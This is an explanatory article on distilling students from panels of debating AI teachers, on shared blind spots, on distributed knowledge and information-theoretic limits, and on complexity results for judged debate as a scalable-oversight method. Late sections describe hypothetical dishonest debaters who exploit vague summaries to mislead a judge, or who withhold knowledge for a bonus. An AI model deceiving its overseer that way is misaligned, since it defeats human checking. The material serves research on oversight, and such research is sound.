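# Shared blind spots and the limits of what a group of AI teachers can teach by debating

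## The claim that a group of teachers has a ceiling

Developers often train one AI model, the student, on the output of another, the teacher. This procedure is usually called knowledge distillation. It can transfer the abilities of a large, expensive model to a small, cheap one, or merge several specialist models into one. The teacher provides a training signal, which is the labels, scores or target probabilities that the student trains on.

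Some recent methods replace the single teacher with a panel, a group of teachers whose outputs the developer combines, and let its members discuss each question before the student learns from them. The aim is for the teachers to correct one another and pass on fewer mistakes than any of them would alone. Research on debate between AI systems suggests that discussion can bring out only what some teacher knows or the group can work out, and that it helps only where there is a way to confirm the result.

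### How a student comes to share its teacher's mistakes

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. In classical distillation, as Song and Zheng (2026) describe it in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, the student learns to match this whole set of probabilities, which carries more information than the teacher's top choice alone. Write q(a) for the teacher's probability of token a, and π(a) for the student's. Training then lowers the quantity

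−Σ q(a) log π(a),

which reaches its minimum when π equals q. Nothing in the formula refers to the truth. If the teacher puts a probability of 0.8 on a wrong date, the student gets its best score by putting 0.8 on the same wrong date.

The student can train on text the teacher wrote, or it can write its own answers while the teacher grades every token. The second method, called on-policy distillation, covers situations that never arise in the teacher's own answers, such as the line after the student makes a calculation error. The teacher's grades in those situations are only as good as its understanding of them.

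Students tend to copy their teachers' errors, but whether they do depends a good deal on the details of training. In *ErrOPD*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tuned teachers to close a list one item early in about a fifth of their outputs, a mistake the students almost never made. They then distilled the students with two versions of the matching objective. Forward KL pushes the student towards the teacher in proportion to the gap between their probabilities, and it raised the students' error rate by 13 to 23 percentage points within 42 training steps. Reverse KL also scales each push by the student's own probability of making that choice, so a mistake the student hardly ever makes is hardly reinforced. For a teacher that errs 20% of the time and a student that errs 0.07% of the time, the starting push is about 0.008 under reverse KL, against 0.4 under forward KL. Under reverse KL, the error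 rate rose by less than 0.05 points. Part of this protection was only delay, since some students picked up the mistake in runs five times as long. In one model family, students that already made the mistake in as few as 0.11% of their samples adopted it within the 42 steps.

Students also inherit errors that nobody planted in their teachers. Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, trained more than 4,000 models and found that students often came to resemble their teachers only slightly. Where the resemblance was substantial, agreement usually rose more on the teacher's wrong answers than on its right ones. This may be partly because two competent models already agree on most of what both get right, which leaves less room for agreement to rise there. *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for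 Efficient Jet Tagging?* (2026) compared 30 teacher–student pairs of models that classify particle sprays in collider data. In every pair, the student repeated more of its teacher's mistakes than the same student did when trained without a teacher. Distillation still removed many more mistakes than it added.

### Why several teachers might do better

Suppose three teachers each answer 80% of questions correctly, and their errors are independent. At least two of them are right on 89.6% of questions, so a majority vote is more accurate than any single teacher. Exactly one is right on another 9.6%, and the other two can outvote it. Discussion is attractive for these questions because the correct teacher might persuade the others. All three are wrong on the remaining 0.8%.

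The panel's coverage, the share of questions that at least one member answers correctly, is 99.2%. A shared blind spot is a question that every member gets wrong or cannot answer.

All of this assumes that the teachers err independently. If the three teachers fail on the same questions, coverage falls back to 80% and discussion can't recover any more correct answers. *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) studied panels whose members each solve a problem alone, and found that separately trained models tend to give different wrong answers, which makes agreement a useful sign of correctness. But a panel can also agree unanimously on a wrong answer, and agreement alone can't distinguish this from a unanimous correct answer. The paper calls the probability of this the "shared-error floor". In its simplest form, it is the probability that all M members err, multiplied by sᴹ, where s is the chance that an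 erring member gives the one popular wrong answer.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) claim in *MAD-OPD* that debate among teachers breaks the "single-teacher capability ceiling", under which a student inherits its only teacher's errors. Their claim doesn't settle whether the group also has a ceiling.

### Two procedures that share the name "debate"

The literature uses "debate" for two arrangements, which *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026) separates by purpose. In peer discussion, models exchange answers and revise them to produce a better joint answer, with no separate judge. In judged debate, the debaters argue before a judge, who decides the outcome but may be unable to produce or verify the answer unaided. Judged debate goes back to *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), which proposed a zero-sum game in which two AI agents take turns making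 short statements and a human then decides which of them gave the most true and useful information.

Peer discussion and judged debate can both supply a training signal, but they have different criteria for success. Peer discussion succeeds if the group ends up more accurate than its members were. Judged debate succeeds if the judge is more accurate with the debate than without it, even if the debaters knew the answer from the start. So a proof that debaters learn nothing from each other doesn't show that judged debate fails, and an experiment in which judges pick the right side isn't evidence that models discover anything by talking to each other.

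In *The Reasoning Trap*, Shin (2026) conflates what debaters can learn from each other with what they can teach a judge. Shin derives a bound showing that when copies of one model rework each other's outputs, and each round depends only on the round before, the outputs cannot on average gain information about the evidence. Shin uses this bound to argue against proposals for supervising AI through judged debate, though without concluding that such supervision is impossible. But those proposals can work without the debaters' information growing from round to round, as long as some of it reaches a judge who lacked it, and the bound does not address what the judge can learn.

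### The ceiling argument

Let an answer count as *held* if some teacher has it, or if the teachers could work it out from what they have between them. Let it count as *checkable* if something available during training can tell it apart from a wrong answer. The argument then runs:

1. What the teachers say depends only on what they hold, what they are given and what they can compute.
2. A correct statement improves the training signal only if something tells it apart from a wrong one.
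3. So the signal cannot be reliably right beyond what is both held and checkable.

The claim that discussion adds no facts of its own is close to a truism, and Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026) proves a version of it in *PACE*. Suppose the members of a group share some material and each also has some private evidence. If the private evidence, taken together, carries no information about the answer beyond the shared material, then neither does the transcript of any discussion, whatever its rules or length. This is because each message is produced from what its sender already had, plus chance, and reworking data cannot create information about the thing the data describe.

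The proof assumes an ideal reader who extracts everything the material contains. Real models miss some of it, so further computation on the same prompt, including discussion, can still improve their answers. According to *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), three agents that run on one model and read the same documents can point one another to overlooked details and average out random variation, but they cannot supply a missing source.

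Pooling can achieve more than this when the members hold different things. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's example amounts to three people who each hold a card marked 0 or 1 and want to know whether the total is odd. One or two cards are no help, so they need all three. "Held" therefore has to cover what the group could work out. But to get the answer, the members must also disclose their cards, pass the values on correctly and add them up.

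The demand for a check comes from work on judged debate. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano looked for a procedure that would let people learn anything a model knows. They concluded that when debaters have limited computing power, people can essentially trust only the conclusions that this much computing power is enough to verify. Their reasoning also applies to human experts. An expert may be justified in being 90% confident of something but unable to write down, in reasonable time, an argument whose every step a layperson could verify, because the confidence rests on concepts and long experience. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar finding by psychologists who study human teams. On problems with a definite answer, a group's success depends on whether the member who has the solution can demonstrate it to the others.

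The premise about checking is the easier of the two to dispute, because a check need not be conclusive. Where errors are independent, a plain vote is a weak check, since it favours right answers on average even if nobody follows the reasoning. How well an answer can be checked therefore depends on who is checking and how much effort they can make. The word "reliably" in the conclusion also matters, because a panel can be right about something it could never confirm, but a developer can't know which of its answers those are.

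Crossing the two conditions gives four cases, here with an everyday example of each:

| | Checkable | Not checkable |
|---|---|---|
| **Held** | One of three housemates remembers that the spare key is under the flowerpot. Someone lifts the pot. | One of three sisters correctly remembers the first song at their parents' wedding. The other two remember a different song, and no recording or other witness exists. |
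| **Not held** | Nobody remembers the three-digit code of an old suitcase, but the lock either opens or stays shut. | The family wonders how many people crossed the town bridge on a certain day in 1900. Nobody counted. |

Discussion is fully effective only in the spare key example. One of the three sisters knows the right song, but nothing in the conversation shows that she is right. The sisters will probably choose the wrong song by two votes to one, and a student trained on their verdict would learn that wrong answer.

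The suitcase is different because people can't open it by talking, but they can open it within a thousand tries. Each try gives them a fact that nobody in the room had, and once the lock opens, they have the code and can check it. In AI training, an outside check plays the same role as the lock. It is a test whose result does not come from the teachers' judgment, such as running a program or checking a formal proof. The argument allows for this because the teachers are given the test's result.

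No method helps with the bridge question, but if the training procedure requires a target for every question, the panel will still produce a number and the student will learn it. Unless the procedure allows the panel to abstain, that guess is treated in the training data the same way as the answer about the spare key.

### When the panel is also the checker

A panel without an outside judge has to check its own work, so the same misconception can both produce a wrong answer and let it pass the check. Suppose a teacher errs on 20% of questions, and a checker overlooks one error in five at random. Then 4% of all answers are wrong and still pass. If the checker has the same misconceptions as the teacher, it overlooks every error, and the figure rises to 20%.

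Experiments also suggest this. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested six models as checkers of answers to questions about medical images. All six accepted their own wrong answers more often than other models' wrong answers, even though they weren't told which model had written each answer. This held after adjusting for how readily checkers accepted each model's errors in general. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that a model also accepts another model's wrong answers more often when the two models' solutions are more alike, even across model families.

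Using different models helps, up to a point. Liu had several selectors choose among the same twelve candidate solutions to each of 30 problems from a 2024 mathematics competition. The model that scored its own candidates chose correctly on 30% of the problems, while choosing by agreement with a panel of separately trained models was correct on 56.7%. No selector could have done better, because the remaining problems had no correct candidate. The sample is small, and the panel members never saw one another's answers, so they kept an independence that models lose when they discuss a problem.

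### What the group knows, what it yields, what the student learns

A "ceiling" can mean a limit on what the group knows, on what its discussion produces, or on what the student learns. People often treat evidence about one of these limits as evidence about another.

Coverage is the usual, rough estimate of what a group knows. It leaves out answers the members could reach only by pooling what they know, like the sum of the three cards. It also counts lucky guesses. Four teachers that guess independently and at random on four-option questions would "cover" 68% of them.

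A group's discussion can fall well short of that ceiling. Pappu and colleagues had teams of four models talk for four rounds, then took a majority vote. On standard AI benchmarks, the teams fell short of their best member by 6.3% to 41.1%, even when the researchers told them which member that was. The teams had the knowledge to do better but failed to use all of it. A disappointing discussion is therefore poor evidence that a group has reached the limit of what it knows, and a better procedure might recover the difference.

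The student's limit is also separate, because the premises concern the signal and the student has abilities of its own. A strong model trained only on a weaker model's labels can outperform the weaker model. This is called weak-to-strong generalization. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) describes the best-known demonstration, in which a model at the level of GPT-4, supervised only by one at the level of GPT-2, recovered a substantial part of the performance gap between them. Existing explanations attribute the effect to some advantage of the student, such as greater capacity, stronger constraints on what it can fit, or training that stops before it absorbs the teacher's errors. The paper studies a simpler possibility, that the student has too few labelled examples to reproduce its teacher exactly.

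In each of these accounts, the student does better because it copies its teacher imperfectly. Shared blind spots are probably the hardest errors to escape this way, because when a panel gives the same wrong answer every time, the student can learn it as a consistent pattern.

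## Proofs about what a group can know between its members

In the ceiling argument, the teachers hold an answer if they could work it out by combining what they know, even if none of them knows it yet. If holding an answer required at least one teacher to know it already, the premise that discussion surfaces only what the teachers hold would be false. Suppose teacher A knows p and teacher B knows that p implies q. Neither knows q, but B can infer it once A mentions p.

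*Varieties of Distributed Knowledge* (Galimullin and Kuijer, 2025) introduces its subject with this example. In a larger version, from van der Hoek, van Linder and Meyer's *Group Knowledge Isn't Always Distributed (Neither Is It Always Implicit)*, three computer scientists are working on the conjecture that P ≠ NP. One has proved a lemma, another has proved a different lemma, and the third has proved that the two lemmas together imply the conjecture. If they met at a conference, they could combine their results into a proof that none of them had alone.

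### Distributed knowledge

Epistemic logic, the branch of logic that deals with knowledge, defines exactly what such a group knows between its members. An agent knows a statement if the statement is true in every possible world (a complete description of how things might be) that the agent cannot rule out. A group has *distributed knowledge* of a statement if the statement is true in every world that remains after excluding those that at least one member can rule out.

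Suppose three bits have the values 1, 0 and 1. A knows only bit 1, B knows only bit 2, and nobody knows bit 3. A cannot rule out the worlds 100, 101, 110 and 111, and B cannot rule out 000, 001, 100 and 101. Only 100 and 101 are in both lists. The sum of bits 1 and 2 is odd in both of these worlds, so the parity of those two bits is distributed knowledge, even though A and B each started with two worlds where it was odd and two where it was even. The group cannot determine bit 3 or the parity of all three bits, because both differ between the two remaining worlds.

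A group can therefore sometimes overcome a blind spot that its members share. One message between A and B is enough to answer the parity question, but they cannot learn bit 3 from any exchange with each other.

Distributed knowledge describes what a group knows before anyone speaks, which matters for statements about the members' own ignorance. Galimullin and Kuijer discuss sentences of the form "p is true, but A does not know it". If B knows p and A knows that A doesn't know p, the pair has distributed knowledge of the sentence. Once B tells A that p is true, the sentence becomes false, and they learn only that it used to be true. Facts about the outside world don't change when someone mentions them.

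### When talking does not reach distributed knowledge

The definition depends only on which worlds the members can exclude, not on whether they could put this into words. Van der Hoek and colleagues therefore propose an extra requirement, the *principle of full communication*: whatever a group knows should follow from statements that individual members know, so that they could reach it by telling one another. They prove that distributed knowledge does not always meet this requirement.

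Roelofsen's *Bisimulation and Distributed Knowledge Revisited* (2005) gives a counterexample with four worlds. The statement p is true in worlds 1 and 3 and false in 2 and 4. A cannot tell 1 from 2, or 3 from 4. B cannot tell 2 from 3, or 4 from 1. If the actual world is 1, A considers 1 and 2 possible, and B considers 1 and 4 possible. World 1 is the only one they both consider possible, so p is distributed knowledge.

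Now suppose that A and B can talk only about p and about who knows what. In all four worlds, neither of them knows whether p is true, so saying so rules out no world. To help B, A would have to tell B that the world is not 4. But A cannot rule out world 2, and in this language exactly the same statements are true in worlds 2 and 4. Anything A knows and can express is therefore also true in world 4, so it cannot help B.

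Van der Hoek and colleagues also prove that the principle holds whenever the number of worlds is finite and, for any two of them, some statement is true in one and false in the other. The three bits meet both conditions because each world has its own string of digits.

The right definition depends on how the members can share information. Galimullin and Kuijer compare twelve versions without choosing between them. The standard definition includes information that the members could combine only by pointing at worlds or merging their neural networks. *Group knowledge and individual introspection* (2023) instead defines distributed knowledge as what the members come to know by communicating, so the principle holds automatically. This definition is better suited to teachers that exchange text. Natural language is far richer than the language in Roelofsen's example, so a lack of words is probably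 a minor obstacle for dates or bits. It may matter more for judgments that rest on long experience, like those of the expert who cannot write out the reasons for their confidence.

### Estimates can leave out what the group needs

Even when the members can express what they know, they may exchange the wrong information. Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, describe one agent that knows which of two connector types a customer ordered and another that knows which type arrived. If both types were equally likely and the type that arrived was independent of the type ordered, each agent should put the probability of a match at 50%, whichever type it saw. The agents would therefore learn nothing by exchanging these estimates, but they could tell whether the order was correct by exchanging the connector types.

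Chu and Shen tested language models on a harder version, in which the capacity and temperature ratings also had to fit. Combining the agents' probabilities gave the right answer in 44 of 60 cases for each of three models. When a fixed rule forwarded the specifications themselves to a model, the model was right in all 60. Two of the three models had reported exactly the correct probabilities, so their errors came from the format of the messages, not from bad estimates.

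Estimates are sufficient when the members' evidence is independent once the true answer is given. Suppose a machine is as likely to be faulty as not, and three instruments that are each right 70% of the time all indicate a fault. Each reading alone justifies odds of 7 to 3. Multiplying the three gives 343 to 27, or a probability of about 93%, and nobody needs to see the readings. In general, with n agents and a shared starting probability P₀,

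log-odds(group) = Σ log-odds(Pᵢ) − (n − 1) log-odds(P₀).

The subtraction stops the group from counting its shared starting point n times.

In distillation, a developer who averages the teachers' probabilities would give the student a target of 70% for the faulty machine, when the evidence supports 93%. For the connectors, the target would be 50%, even though the teachers together could have settled the question.

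Agreement is also a poor sign that a group has pooled its information. According to *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), Aaronson showed that two ideal reasoners can come close to agreement by exchanging a number of bits that does not depend on how much each knows. The estimate they agree on can still be far from the one they would reach by sharing everything. In an example from *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals* (2021), Alice and Bob each hold one bit and estimate the chance that the sum is odd. Both put it at one half, so they agree from the start and learn nothing from each other.

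The same paper proves that agreement brings the pair close to the pooled estimate when their signals are substitutes, meaning roughly that each person's evidence adds less the more evidence one already has. *False Consensus, Information Theory, and Prediction Markets* (2022) proves a similar result for evidence that is independent given the answer. Parity is the opposite case, because each bit is worthless without the other. A developer who ends a discussion as soon as the teachers agree may therefore end it before they have combined any of their evidence.

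The order of speaking affects how much the members have to say. Suppose one agent holds a table of 1,024 yes-or-no entries and another knows which entry they need. If only the holder of the table may speak, the message must grow in proportion to the table for the answer to be reliable. If the other agent asks first, ten bits are enough for the question and one for the reply. These limits apply to ideal agents, and real ones often do much worse. Chu and Shen cite a benchmark in which groups with scattered information were right 30.1% of the time, against 80.7% for a single agent that had all of it.

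### The limit from the data processing inequality

Distributed knowledge describes only what is certain, but teachers mostly have partial evidence. In information theory, the *mutual information* I(X; Y) measures how much evidence Y gives about X. It is the average number of bits by which seeing Y reduces uncertainty about X.

Let X be the fact in question. Let Z be everything the teachers start from, namely their weights, their prompts and any documents in them. The teachers produce a transcript T from Z and some random numbers R, which are independent of both X and Z. There are two ways to split up the information that Z and T together carry about X:

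I(X; Z, T) = I(X; Z) + I(X; T | Z) = I(X; T) + I(X; Z | T).

The bar means "given". Once Z is fixed, only R can make the transcript vary, and R has nothing to do with the fact. So I(X; T | Z) is zero, and

I(X; T) = I(X; Z) − I(X; Z | T) ≤ I(X; Z).

This is the data processing inequality. The subtracted term is the information that the inputs contain about the fact but the transcript leaves out. It can't be negative, so the transcript never contains more information about the fact than the inputs do.

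If the three bits are random and independent, neither A's bit nor B's carries any information about the parity of bits 1 and 2 on its own, but together they carry one bit of information about it. The limit therefore applies to the teachers' combined inputs, and it can be higher than the sum of what each input provides separately. The inputs carry no information about bit 3, so the transcript doesn't either. A teacher that guesses bit 3 will be right half the time, but readers can't tell which guesses are right.

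If a teacher looks something up during the discussion, the result is a new input, and the limit then applies to Z and that result together. Running a program on material the teachers already have adds no new input, because the program only processes Z, even if no teacher could have worked out its output unaided.

The inequality describes averages, so it may seem an odd fit for a single fixed fact. *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021) proves a counterpart for individual objects. No deterministic algorithm can increase the information that one object contains about another by more than a constant, and adding random choices helps only with negligible probability.

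Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, apply the same inequality to groups of agents. They compare a single agent that sees a full context with a group whose members pass on messages made from that context. The messages contain no more information about the answer than the context does, so the single agent can do at least as well as the group. As *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) points out, this assumes that the single agent makes perfect use of a long context. When Tran and Kiela heavily corrupted the context, the group did better.

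Their argument has little force against a panel of different models because it requires one agent that has all the group's knowledge. No such agent exists when the teachers' knowledge is in different sets of weights, and messages between the teachers may be the most practical way to combine that knowledge.

### Whether information must decline from round to round

The data processing inequality limits the transcript as a whole. Shin's theorem about repeated discussion makes the stronger claim that information can only decline as the rounds go on. Write E for the evidence supplied at the start, O⁰ for the agents' initial answers and Oᵗ for their outputs in round t. If each round's outputs come only from those of the round before, then E → O⁰ → O¹ → … forms a chain, and applying the inequality at every link gives

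I(E; Oᵗ⁺¹) ≤ I(E; Oᵗ).

Shin lists four conditions: all agents share one set of weights, they receive the evidence only once, each round depends only on the previous round and the weights, and the procedure combines the agents' outputs symmetrically. The result depends mostly on the third condition, which discussion procedures often violate by keeping the question, the documents and all earlier messages in each agent's prompt.

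In the opening round of the bits example, A states bit 1 and B states bit 2, so their outputs carry two bits of information about the evidence. In the next round both write "I agree", which carries none. If the agents can now see only those replies, the values are lost. If they can still see the earlier messages, they can state both values again and add the parity, which brings the information back to two bits. The steady decline in Shin's theorem therefore happens because the agents lose access to earlier messages.

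Agents that can reread only earlier messages cannot recover more about the evidence than the opening answers contained. Rereading the evidence raises that limit to what the evidence itself contains. Shin acknowledges that the theorem does not cover procedures that reread the evidence, and proves a companion result for them.

The theorem also covers only the supplied evidence, with the weights held fixed, but much of what teachers know is in their weights. Suppose B learned a date in training, no document mentions it, and B brings it up only in round 3. Information about the date then rises in round 3, although information about the documents may not. Shin extends the bound to debates between different models, arguing that diversity changes the speed of the decline but not its direction. This follows for the documents, given the other conditions, but it does not cover the date, which is the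 kind of knowledge that makes a mixed panel attractive.

Shin adds that the loss is strict whenever a step can turn different outputs into the same result, as a majority vote does. This is too strong, since replacing two wordings of the same claim with one loses nothing about the evidence. A vote does limit how much information reaches the student, because a verdict with N possible values carries at most log₂ N bits. A student that trains only on yes-or-no labels therefore receives at most one bit per question, however much the teachers discussed.

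### Missing information and missing computation

Anyone asked which two prime numbers multiply to give 8,051 already has all the information needed, because the number determines the answer, 83 and 97. Someone who can't answer lacks computation, whereas someone who can't name bit 3 lacks information. The data processing inequality is no obstacle to finding the primes, because the inputs leave no uncertainty for the transcript to remove.

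The standard theory does not capture this difference. The logic that van der Hoek and colleagues use assumes that every agent knows all the theorems of the logic and everything that follows from what it knows, so an agent would never need time to factor a number. Mutual information is similarly idealised, since it measures what a reader with unlimited computing power could extract.

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) removes the idealisation by measuring information relative to an observer with limited computing time. A deterministic computation can create information on this measure. For example, a pseudorandom generator turns a short seed into a long string that such an observer cannot predict, even though the string contains no more information than the seed by the classical measure. *Information, Processes and Games* (2016) makes a related point about database queries, whose results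 follow logically from the data but are useful because they make one item explicit and discard the rest. Whether this counts as an increase in information depends on who is using the result.

Chu and Shen directly observed a model making errors for lack of computation, even though it had the necessary information. They gave it a complete table of 1,024 entries, written in a compact code, and the position of the entry it needed. With 4,096 tokens for reasoning, the model found the right entry in 22 of 25 cases. With 32,768 tokens and identical prompts, it found the right entry in all 25.

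Discussion can help with both kinds of shortage, but it has more competition in one of them:

| Question | One teacher thinks for longer | A and B exchange what they know |
|---|---|---|
| Which primes multiply to 8,051? | Can solve it | Can solve it, by adding computation |
| Is the sum of bits 1 and 2 odd? | No help | Solves it |
| What is bit 3? | No help | No help |

For the factoring problem, teachers can split the work or catch each other's mistakes, but a developer could use the same computing power to let a single teacher think for longer. The parity question is different because thinking longer doesn't give A access to B's bit. In practice it can be hard to tell which case applies. Chu and Shen test this by giving one reader all the evidence and seeing whether it still fails. This works for documents, but a developer can't give one model another model's weights to read.

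### How much a different debater could add

The results so far concern what is possible at all. In *Knowledge Divergence and the Value of Debate for Scalable Oversight*, Young (2026) tries to quantify what two models gain by pooling their knowledge. Young represents each possible output as a point in a high-dimensional space. Each model can access only a subspace, a flat region of that space through the origin. An output's score is its extent along one preferred direction w, which represents a written set of principles for good answers.

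A model's best score is the length of the shadow that w casts on the model's subspace. Since w has length 1, the score lies between 0 and 1. Let K be the best score of the stronger debater alone. Let η (eta) be the length of the further part of w that becomes available when the other debater's subspace is added. The two parts are at right angles, so by Pythagoras' theorem the pooled score is √(K² + η²), and

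advantage = √(K² + η²) − K.

For a stronger debater with K = 0.6, this gives:

| η | Pooled score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.632 | 0.032 |
| 0.6 | 0.849 | 0.249 |

Two models with the same subspace gain nothing from debate, and Young concludes that for them it is no better than having one model criticise its own answers. A small amount of extra knowledge adds very little, because the advantage is roughly η²/2K for small η. Tripling η from 0.2 to 0.6 makes the advantage almost eight times larger. The advantage grows smoothly, with no threshold, although Young calls the change a "phase transition". These numbers depend on the choice to measure quality as a length, so they are not forecasts of accuracy.

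If all debaters contribute equally, each new one raises the score by less than the one before. For example, if the score starts at 0.6 and each newcomer's contribution is η = 0.4, the score rises to 0.721, 0.825, 0.917 and 1, in steps of 0.121, 0.104, 0.092 and 0.083. Young also claims that the steps never grow if the developer always adds the debater with the most to contribute. This more general claim is false, and the proof covers only equal contributions.

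Three dimensions are enough for a counterexample. Suppose w points midway between the first two axes. Debater A covers the first axis and debater C the third. Debater B covers a line along the third axis, tilted by one part in ten towards the second. A alone scores 0.707. Adding B raises the score to 0.711, which is more than adding C would. Adding C after B then raises it to 1, because B and C together cover the second axis. As with the two bits whose parity was in question, C helps only in combination with B.

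The formula also depends on debate reaching the pooled optimum, which Young assumes without deriving. Young justifies this by saying that, at equilibrium, debate can access any output in either model's subspace. But choosing the best output from either subspace would score only K, which gives debate no advantage. The formula requires outputs that combine the two subspaces, and these may lie in neither. The theorem therefore gives the benefit of successful pooling but doesn't establish whether debaters would achieve it.

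Young's own analysis includes a game in which they do not. Each debater either contributes its private knowledge or argues for its own position. Both receive the score of the joint result, and a debater that argues for its own position also receives a bonus. Suppose the joint score is 1 if both contribute, 0.7 if both argue, and 0.4 if one contributes and the other argues. Debater A moves first and debater B responds.

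With a bonus of 0.2, both contribute. If A contributes, B gets 1 by contributing and only 0.6 by arguing. A can foresee this, so it contributes and gets 1 rather than the 0.9 it would get by arguing. With a bonus of 0.4, B would still contribute if A did, getting 1 rather than 0.8. But A now gets 1.1 by arguing, so A argues, B does too, and the joint score drops to 0.7. A switches to arguing when the bonus exceeds 0.3, the difference between the joint score when both contribute and the joint score when both argue.

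Young proves that games of this kind exist, but not that they are typical. The result still matters for judged debate, because the incentive to win is supposed to make debaters expose each other's errors. In the zero-sum game of the original debate proposal, the debaters have no joint score, so a debater gains by contributing knowledge only if it helps persuade the judge.

Young also assumes that the debaters play optimally and that the judge scores every output perfectly, and so calls the computed advantage a ceiling on debate's value. The assumption about the judge is more restrictive, because judged debate is meant for judges who cannot score every output perfectly.

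## Proofs about what a debate lets a limited judge confirm

Young's formula does not apply to a judge who cannot score every answer. Proofs from complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require, show that such a judge can still confirm much more than they could work out alone, provided that one of the debaters can find the truth and defend it.

### A claim, two debaters and an oracle

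The debate starts with a claim that is either true or false. Alice defends it, Bob disputes it, and a judge reads some or all of what they write and picks a winner. The judge has limited time, which in complexity theory usually means *polynomial time*, where the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as its square or cube. Trying every n-digit code, by contrast, takes 10ⁿ steps, which is exponential and soon becomes impractical as n grows.

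Many questions also depend on human judgment, such as whether a clinical study has a clear flaw. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) represents this judgment as an *oracle*, a black box that answers a small yes-or-no question in one step. Consulting the oracle takes human time when the judge does it, because a real person has to answer, but a debater can predict what a person would say without taking any. The paper treats the oracle's answers as correct by definition, although real people make mistakes.

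### Settling a whole tree by checking one leaf

Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with the problem of counting prime numbers. In a small example, Alice claims that there are nine primes up to 20, when there are eight. The judge has time to test only one number, so Alice must split her count into two parts, and the judge checks that they add up to her total. Bob chooses the part he thinks is false, Alice splits that part again, and they continue until one number is left for the judge to test.

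| Range in dispute | Alice's count | Her split | True counts | Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–20 | 9 | 5 in 1–10, 4 in 11–20 | 4 and 4 | 1–10 |
| 1–10 | 5 | 3 in 1–5, 2 in 6–10 | 3 and 1 | 6–10 |
| 6–10 | 2 | 1 in 6–8, 1 in 9–10 | 1 and 0 | 9–10 |
| 9–10 | 1 | 9 is prime, 10 is not | 0 and 0 | 9 |

The judge tests 9, finds that it is 3 × 3, and declares Bob the winner. Alice could have put the error elsewhere but couldn't have avoided it, because a false total always has at least one false part. If she had said eight and split her count truthfully, Bob would have had no false part to choose and lost at whichever number he ended up disputing.

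The judge did a few additions and tested one number out of 20. For a million numbers, about 20 splits would be enough. The judge never looks at the other numbers and accepts them only because Bob would have gained by exposing an error in them.

The method also needs a final step that the judge can see. As Irving and colleagues note, debating whether a coin landed heads is pointless if nobody ever reveals the coin. The three sisters who disagree about a wedding song have the same problem because their argument never reaches anything a judge could check.

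### What unlimited debaters can prove

Computer scientists group problems into classes by the resources needed to solve or check them. The class P contains the problems an algorithm can solve in polynomial time. NP contains those for which every "yes" answer has a proof that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. For example, a large sudoku may be hard to solve, but a completed grid is easy to check.

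Irving and colleagues connect these classes to the number of statements the judge hears. Let H be the judge's procedure and q the question. Alice chooses x, Bob replies with y, and the symbols ∃ and ∀ mean "there is" and "for every":

| Statements | When the answer is "yes" | Class |
|---|---|---|
| None | H(q) accepts | P |
| One, by Alice | ∃x: H(q, x) accepts | NP |
| Two | ∃x ∀y: H(q, x, y) accepts | Σ₂P |
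| Polynomially many | ∃x ∀y ∃z …: H accepts | PSPACE |

PSPACE contains every problem that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Counting primes is in PSPACE, because a program can go through the numbers one at a time and store only a running total. So is finding perfect play in a board game with a limited number of moves.

The main theorem is that for any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge for whom optimal play by the debaters gives the right answer. The proof uses the textbook result that any PSPACE problem can be rewritten as an alternating chain of "there is" and "for every". Such a chain describes a debate in which Alice wins if she has a good move for every reply Bob could make.

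This version of debate cannot go beyond PSPACE, because the judge has to read whatever is in dispute. When that is too large to write out, the debaters must summarise it, and a dishonest debater can exploit the summary's vagueness. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, gives the example of a debater who claims there are five primes up to 10, two of them "between 5 and 10". If that range includes 5, it does contain two primes, but the debater has counted 5 twice; if it excludes 5, it contains only one. A debater who never has to define "between" can switch to whichever meaning suits the current challenge.

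Their remedy is *cross-examination*, in which Bob may question a copy of Alice that has not seen the later part of the debate. With a language model, this only requires deleting the later messages. The copy has no information about which part of the argument Bob will attack, so it must commit to one meaning or risk contradicting another copy. Cross-examination raises the limit from PSPACE to NEXP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers have proofs that may be exponentially long.

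Both theorems assume debaters with unlimited computing power. If Alice and Bob argue about the number of primes with up to 100 digits, 333 splits of the range are enough and the judge's work remains easy. But at the first split, the debaters must know how many of these primes lie in each half. The best counting method that Irving and colleagues cite would take roughly 10⁵⁰ steps. They call their results analogies and do not expect practical learning algorithms to reach all of PSPACE.

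### What debaters with limited computing power can prove

Under the limit that Barnes and Christiano found, the judge can trust only conclusions in the smaller class MA if the debaters have only polynomial time. The letters stand for Merlin, a wizard who supplies a proof, and Arthur, a king who checks it. MA resembles NP, except that Arthur may toss coins and occasionally be wrong. If the claim is true, some proof convinces him with a probability above two-thirds, and if it is false, every proof convinces him with a probability below one-third.

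The drop from NEXP to MA occurs because a limited debater can read or write only arguments of polynomial length. If an argument is much larger, Bob may be sure that its conclusion is false but unable to find the flaw. The judge can therefore rely only on arguments in which checking random steps would probably expose an error. These are either short or robust enough that a few wrong steps do not overturn the conclusion. Bob's difficulty in finding flaws has led to new protocols, such as the one in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026).

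Debate is still useful within MA because it saves the judge from having to do the checking. If the debaters can take a million steps and the judge can take only ten, Bob can search a million-step argument and show the judge where to look.

### Doubly-efficient debate

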